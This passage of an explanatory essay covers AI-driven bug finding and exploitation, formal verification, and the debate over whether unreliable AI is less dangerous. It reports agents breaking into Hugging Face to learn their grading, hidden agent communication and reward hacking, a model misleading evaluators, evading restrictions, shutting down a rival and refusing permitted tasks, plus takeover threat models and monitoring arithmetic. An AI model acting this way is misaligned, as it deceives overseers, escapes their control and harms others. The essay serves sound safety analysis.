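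Some models might have memorised the bugs from their training data, so the researchers also asked each model about them without showing it the code. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognised by any model.

| Claude model | Found, out of 21 bugs | Found, out of the nine that no model recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 5 |

Memory therefore explains only part of the improvement. The tests also found 316 other bugs in these old versions, 127 of which were apparently still unknown to the programs' maintainers.

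Models have become better at attacking software too. Anthropic had two of its models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The makers of Firefox had already fixed these flaws, but an attacker could use the same ability on unfixed ones.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

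PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, shows how faster discovery of flaws can help both attackers and defenders. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP. While fixing one of the problems it reported, a developer noticed signs of another in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody could then find a practical way to exploit this second problem. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the security team worked by consensus. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

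On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit with OpenAI's models. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a flaw that let an attacker take control of a server, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. The security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that the underlying flaws had existed for decades and that exploiting them was near the limit of what human researchers could do. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, a consultant said that a person, rather than the models, had decided where to look.

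The audit found an attack in 12 days, but the repair took another 71. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to the major changes PHP's engine needed. AI had also added to the security team's workload. Between July and mid-October, the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 genuine vulnerabilities. AI helped sort the reports, but people made every decision and worked on every fix.

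News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP project brought the release forward by a day, but another company published software containing the fix more than six hours early. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) explains that attackers could study the fix for clues about the flaws before most users could install it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

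Three weeks later, the feared wave of break-ins had not appeared. ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes, partly because the attackers' software was also unreliable. A security researcher said in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that most publicly available attack programs, many written with AI, did not work reliably on real systems. The researcher expected them to improve.

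Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws might have remained harmless if nobody had used AI to show how to exploit them. That would be a good reason to leave them alone if defenders were the only ones with such models. But once attackers have the models too, a flaw that has been safe for decades may become dangerous within weeks. Amazon recorded one attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release. The attacker may have learned of the flaw from a leak, so the attempt doesn't show that anyone else had found it independently.

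A fix also protects only the machines it is installed on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that were no longer officially supported, and the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work. Better models can find bugs faster without getting old installations updated or easing the shortage of staff and funding, and they may help attackers more than defenders wherever updates are slow.

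### What a machine-checked proof shows

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs instead of finding them one at a time. An engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it.

For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, the specification might require the result to be at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If a is at least as large as b, the program returns a, which meets both conditions. Otherwise, it returns b, which also meets them. These cases cover every input, whereas testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would take impractically long.

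A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a useless program can pass if the specification is incomplete. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b. If the engineer requires the result to be at least as large as both but forgets to require that it equal one of them, a program that always returns the largest number the computer can store will also pass.

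A program called a proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, so people do not have to read the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with Claude's help. The proof runs to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of Lean's checker, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that the versions may still share some mistakes, but the checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

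Unreliable AI is well suited to this kind of work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. So even a model that succeeds on only a few attempts in 100 can be useful.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls what all the others can do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about one person-year for every 435 lines of code. Verifying a program of that size was still a large advance, since the programs Parnas had seen proved by 1985 were well under 500 lines long.

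In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as evidence that verification no longer requires years of expert effort. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs.

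Claude turned the existing test programs into specifications and proved that these programs could not crash with a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, on any input up to a set size. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test starts running a library's code. Rocq, a separate program, checked the proofs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* notes that the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux.

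When a proof failed because the code was wrong, Claude repaired the code and proved the new version. One fault it found, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary testing could easily miss that combination for years, much as it could miss the IBM faults that each appeared once in 5,000 years.

The comparison with seL4 overstates the newer project's achievement, because the newer proofs establish much less about each program. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a verified image decoder could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy the property that Claude proved. The line counts are also misleading. The AI-written proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the total for seL4, which suggests that they are verbose rather than deep.

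Later projects proved properties closer to what users want. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind verified the library behind the messaging service Signal. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified code and cover the security of its encryption, including that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.

| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof |
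|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel does what its specification requires | 200,000 |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Tests of 123 libraries cause no memory errors, up to a set input size | 180 million |
| AlphaProof Code | Signal's library keeps messages secure in several defined ways | 6.5 million |

### What remains outside the proof

A proof about a program also relies on a description of the machine that runs it. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules describing how the processor behaves. If one of those lines is wrong, the checker may accept a proof of the wrong thing. Reading 26,000 lines carefully is hard, but much easier than 6.5 million.

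Part of this foundation depends on the processor. Most servers use x86 processors, and the RISC-V proofs do not cover the x86 versions of the same libraries. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof covering the whole execution of one x86 program and says that x86 is notably harder to model.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Anthropic's test on the 21 known bugs supports their claim. Much of the difficulty in that test lay in working out what the program should do. When Claude Mythos 5 had only the source code, its best method found 11 of the bugs. When researchers also told it which rule the program had to obey, the same method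 found 20, and another found all 21.

Brooks would probably have called writing the proof an accidental difficulty and deciding what to prove an essential one. AI can also help decide what to prove. In the Signal project, an agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, but people still had to judge whether the specifications described the security users need.

Past failures show which problems a proof could prevent. To prove that Ariane 5's guidance software could not fail, engineers would have had to state the assumption that the rocket's sideways motion stayed below a certain value, and they could have checked that assumption against the planned flight path. CrowdStrike's program crashed because it read a value that did not exist, the kind of error that Claude ruled out in the 123 libraries. But proving that the landing software at Munich followed its radio signal correctly would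 not have kept the aircraft on the runway, because the signal was wrong. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

### Why the proofs do not cover a neural network's behavior

A proof that an AI system will never delete a database by mistake or help a user commit a crime would be very useful. The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, so engineers could in principle prove that it multiplies and adds the weights correctly. That would not show that the weights produce good answers, just as proving that a calculator works does not show that a tax return is honest.

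FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside researchers, produces a mathematical proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), this would let a customer check that a provider had not secretly substituted a cheaper model. The reply could still be false or dangerous. The developers also do not promise that their paper, verified protocol and working code match, so even this narrower guarantee depends on people checking that they do.

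Researchers can prove some things about what a neural network does. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers could write an exact rule, such as how a network should rate a manoeuvre when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, and prove that the network followed it for every combination of inputs the rule covered.

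Proofs of this kind take a great deal of computation as networks grow. Faster computers and better methods may help with that, but they help less with the missing specification. For a network that recognises stop signs, researchers can try to prove that small changes to a particular photograph never change the answer. They can't prove that it recognises every stop sign, because nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show one. Researchers train networks for this task largely because they lack such a formula.

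The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on facts outside the conversation. A nurse and a poisoner might ask for a drug's lethal dose in identical words. A model could obey a precise rule that forbids certain words and still give dangerous help in other words.

Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around a model. In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops proofs about the seL4 kernel, completed a proof that on one family of processors, and under a stated list of assumptions, the kernel prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. A similar proof could show that an agent's account cannot delete a live database, whatever the model tries, but not that the agent will use its remaining permissions sensibly.

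## Whether unreliable AI is less dangerous, 2023 to 2026

People can limit an AI agent's permissions and even prove that the limits hold, but they still have to worry about what it does within them. Some researchers worry less because agents fail so often, reasoning that a system that can't reliably do a week of office work probably can't overthrow a government. Others think the failures are the main danger, or that they offer only temporary protection.

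### Why errors might protect people

A large harmful plan requires many steps to go right, so even an agent that usually succeeds at each step may have little chance of completing them all. Its mistakes also attract attention, which helps anyone trying to stop it. And organisations have good reasons not to trust an agent with anything important while it keeps failing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, based much of their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this last point. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In their view, the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people use it, so the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of research. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero,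 a DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human within hours because it could play against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor cite such failures to explain why organisations that make important predictions about people mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. But the example also weakens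 their argument, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone discovered how bad it was.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would put such a system in charge of anything important, because it would already have failed at smaller jobs. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. They expect poorly controlled AI to be "too error prone to make business sense". They point out that Waymo had the best safety record and the most success among driverless car companies, while Cruise closed and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

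### The critics and the Hugging Face break-in

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputed six of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could keep it under control without aligning it. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people by automating AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to some of their critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). A survey had found that most American doctors used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. On safety, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and required no scientific breakthroughs. They also thought many limits on AI's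 power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself.

In 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents tested these views. While OpenAI was evaluating them, the agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how they were being graded. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that the attacks ran from May to late July and involved more than 1,200 agents. Thousands of agents had started exchanging messages on a hidden board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and attributed the attacks to the agents' extreme persistence on difficult tasks, unauthorised communication and reward hacking, which means getting a high score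 in a way the tester did not intend.

These agents could do harm without first proving themselves in small jobs. Nobody had put them to work for customers or given them any authority over Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they now write that controlling agents is not a solved problem. They say people will manage it as agents improve only if they invest enough in research, practical tools and changes to how companies work.

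The incident fits their expectations better in another respect. The public learned about the agents' behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and reacted fiercely. If dangerous behavior generally appears in this clumsy form first, people get a chance to respond, though they do not always take it. Olson reports that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

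### When retries replace reliability

An agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if it can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. An agent with a tenth of that success rate needs about ten times as many attempts, which may not cost much if computation is cheap. The agent or its user also has to recognise the successful attempt.

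Attempts to break into computers often meet both conditions, because they are cheap and the attacker can usually tell whether one has worked. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of several hundred attempts on Firefox. That rate would be far too low for an employee's ordinary work, but an attacker may need only one success. Kapoor and Narayanan now treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk for a similar reason, which is that cyberattacks have properties that let agents carry them out on their own.

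Retrying helps much less when failures are correlated. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 1% because 2% of targets have a weakness that it exploits half the time, while the rest have none. Then 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target have about a 2% chance of at least one success, compared with 95% if the attempts were independent. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on to another target, but one who needs a particular target can't. A bug in the attacker's software also makes attempts fail together, as it did in many of the attacks on PHP servers.

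It also matters whether anybody notices the failures. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt alerts someone who then stops the agent for good. On each attempt the agent succeeds with probability p, gets caught with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise tries again. With no limit on the number of attempts, its chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The table gives the results for an agent with a 1% chance per attempt.

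| Chance that a failed attempt gets the agent stopped | Chance that it eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Catching one failed attempt in ten therefore reduces the agent's chance of succeeding from near certainty to 9%, even if each attempt is no harder. The calculation assumes that catching one copy of the agent stops all the others, which would be false if nobody knew the others existed.

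Some failures are irreversible. When an agent cannot retry, its reliability matters as much as it did for the missile defence that Parnas criticised, which had to work the first time. The ability to retry is especially important in long plans. If a plan has ten stages that each succeed 1% of the time, and any failure means starting over, the agent will complete it about once in 100 billion billion tries. If the agent can keep its progress and repeat only the stage that failed, it needs about 1,000 attempts at individual stages in total. A takeover would probably include some stages that the agent could repeat and some that it could not, and a failure in an open conflict with a government might well end the attempt.

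Unreliability therefore protects well against plans that an agent has to get right the first time while people are watching, but poorly against attacks that take little effort and that nobody notices, particularly if hitting any one of many targets is enough.

### Reliable systems with the wrong aim

The retry argument concerns whether an AI can achieve a harmful aim. Making the AI more reliable does not settle whether it has such an aim. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in which it scored points by hitting targets. Its developers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for scoring points, which it did quite dependably by circling indefinitely and hitting the same targets.

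Better reliability can make some outcomes worse. For example, a company might give an agent a million tasks, and in 1,000 of them the agent might pursue a wrong aim, such as hiding a failure from the user. If the agent succeeds at half of what it attempts, it achieves the wrong aim 500 times and fails at almost 500,000 ordinary tasks. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it fails at only about 10,000 ordinary tasks but achieves the wrong aim 990 times. The company is still better off with the more reliable agent, unless achieving the wrong aim does about 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. Hiding a failure in a sales report would hardly ever do that much harm, but a successful takeover would do far more.

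Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system with a wrong aim would reveal it in less important work. This seems right for a system that misbehaves openly. It is less convincing for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and early use but not once it has enough power. They accept that some deception already occurs but call it an engineering problem. Developers have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internals, and better AI also helps them detect deception.

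Recent tests show that the problem is real, but not how large it is. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026) describes a risk report on Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. In some tests the model misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work, or tried to get around the test environment's restrictions. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. It also hid some of its bad behavior from the people scoring it. The researchers set up extreme conditions to provoke such behavior, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. But they weaken the assumption that a system has earned more authority once it has passed its earlier tests.

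The same model sometimes refused permitted tasks because it judged them harmful. Anthropic was concerned that a model that refuses instructions in one situation and evades restrictions in another is hard to predict. Alignment can therefore be unreliable too, with a model acting on good aims in most situations and on bad ones in a few that nobody has tested.

### When the failures are the danger

Gary Marcus, who objected to METR's 50% standard, has long argued that AI does not have to be highly capable to be dangerous. In a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that in the near term he was worried about mediocre AI, not superintelligent machines. He meant unreliable systems that have huge numbers of users and access to other software. On this view, unreliability makes AI dangerous, and the risk grows as people connect more things to it. Hägele and colleagues' comparison of AI failures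 to industrial accidents is consistent with this view.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe an extreme case in which a single AI agent controls almost every consumer device and its misbehavior destroys data on a catastrophic scale. CrowdStrike's faulty file showed how quickly identical copies of software can fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the concentration of power more than the AI and recommend decentralisation so that no single failure can reach everyone.

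This danger does not necessarily shrink as models improve. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* notes that Claude Mythos makes mistakes less often than earlier models, but that people will probably give it more important work and supervise it less. If an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in ten, and a person checks everything and catches 90% of the mistakes, one task in 100 is left with a serious mistake. If a newer agent makes a serious mistake on one task in 50 and the person therefore stops checking, two tasks in 100 are left with one, even though the newer agent makes serious mistakes only a fifth as often.

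After the Hugging Face break-in, Marcus objected to accounts that treated the agents like people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had described them as secret civilisations whose members conspired and sacrificed themselves. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) recommends a critique by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and thought this showed the need for much better testing and isolation. Olson similarly attributes the danger to poor safeguards and to the people at OpenAI responsible for them.

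The incident can be explained without assuming that the agents had feelings, but it was not an ordinary malfunction. Hundreds of agents kept working towards a higher score for weeks and broke into another company's computers in the process. That is closer to competent pursuit of a wrong aim than to random error, and it would be dangerous whether or not the agents felt anything.

Another reply to Marcus is that people usually survive accidents and learn from them. After Cruise's accident in 2023, regulators revoked its licence, and the company soon left the business. An AI takeover, however, might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor add, in Marcus's favour, that learning from accidents depends on tracing the harm to a product. This is fairly easy after a car crash but very hard with social media, where researchers still dispute how much damage recommendation algorithms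 have done.

Marcus's argument has the advantage of needing no forecast, because unreliable systems with too much access are already causing damage. It gives little reason to think that more capable systems would be safe, and he can accept that they might be worse.

### METR's review and Christiano's warning

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in its August report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August report treats misalignment separately from the risks of automated research and of chemical and biological weapons.

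METR had already examined misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 20 October it published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

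METR thought the risk of catastrophic harm was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

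This is the best current support for the view that AI's limitations protect people, but those limitations include more than unreliability. A model may fail at a harmful plan because it makes too many mistakes or because it lacks a necessary skill. Either way, the protection lasts only as long as the limitations do, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

METR measures AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, which gives a rough idea of how long unreliability might delay harm. If the horizon keeps growing at its recent rate, a harmful plan that needs a horizon 100 times as long as the present one would become possible in about two years. The delay could be much longer, because nobody tries to stop the AI in METR's tasks.

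Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects the limits to disappear soon. In a lecture in Toronto on 9 November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped people would be more careful and the chance much lower, but still considered the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies.

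One of his reasons is that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get the high scores that training rewards. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

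His other main reason is the speed of progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI had completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now completed about 40%. He also pointed to the surge of AI results in mathematics in October, and asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. But he thought there could be billions of AI systems within four years that outperform the best humans at everything.

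These reasons support the argument that capable systems can pursue the wrong aims, and they weaken the idea that errors will keep protecting people. An AI that fails at 60% of ten-hour jobs is still unreliable, but after a twentyfold improvement in a year, there is little reason to count on AI staying unreliable. The weakest part of his case is the step from cheating on tests to seizing power, since the agents at OpenAI showed no ambition to seize power.

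Christiano said he had no quantitative model and any number would be a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Those figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. They are compatible with METR's review because METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, while most of the risk Christiano described would come from models that nobody had built yet.
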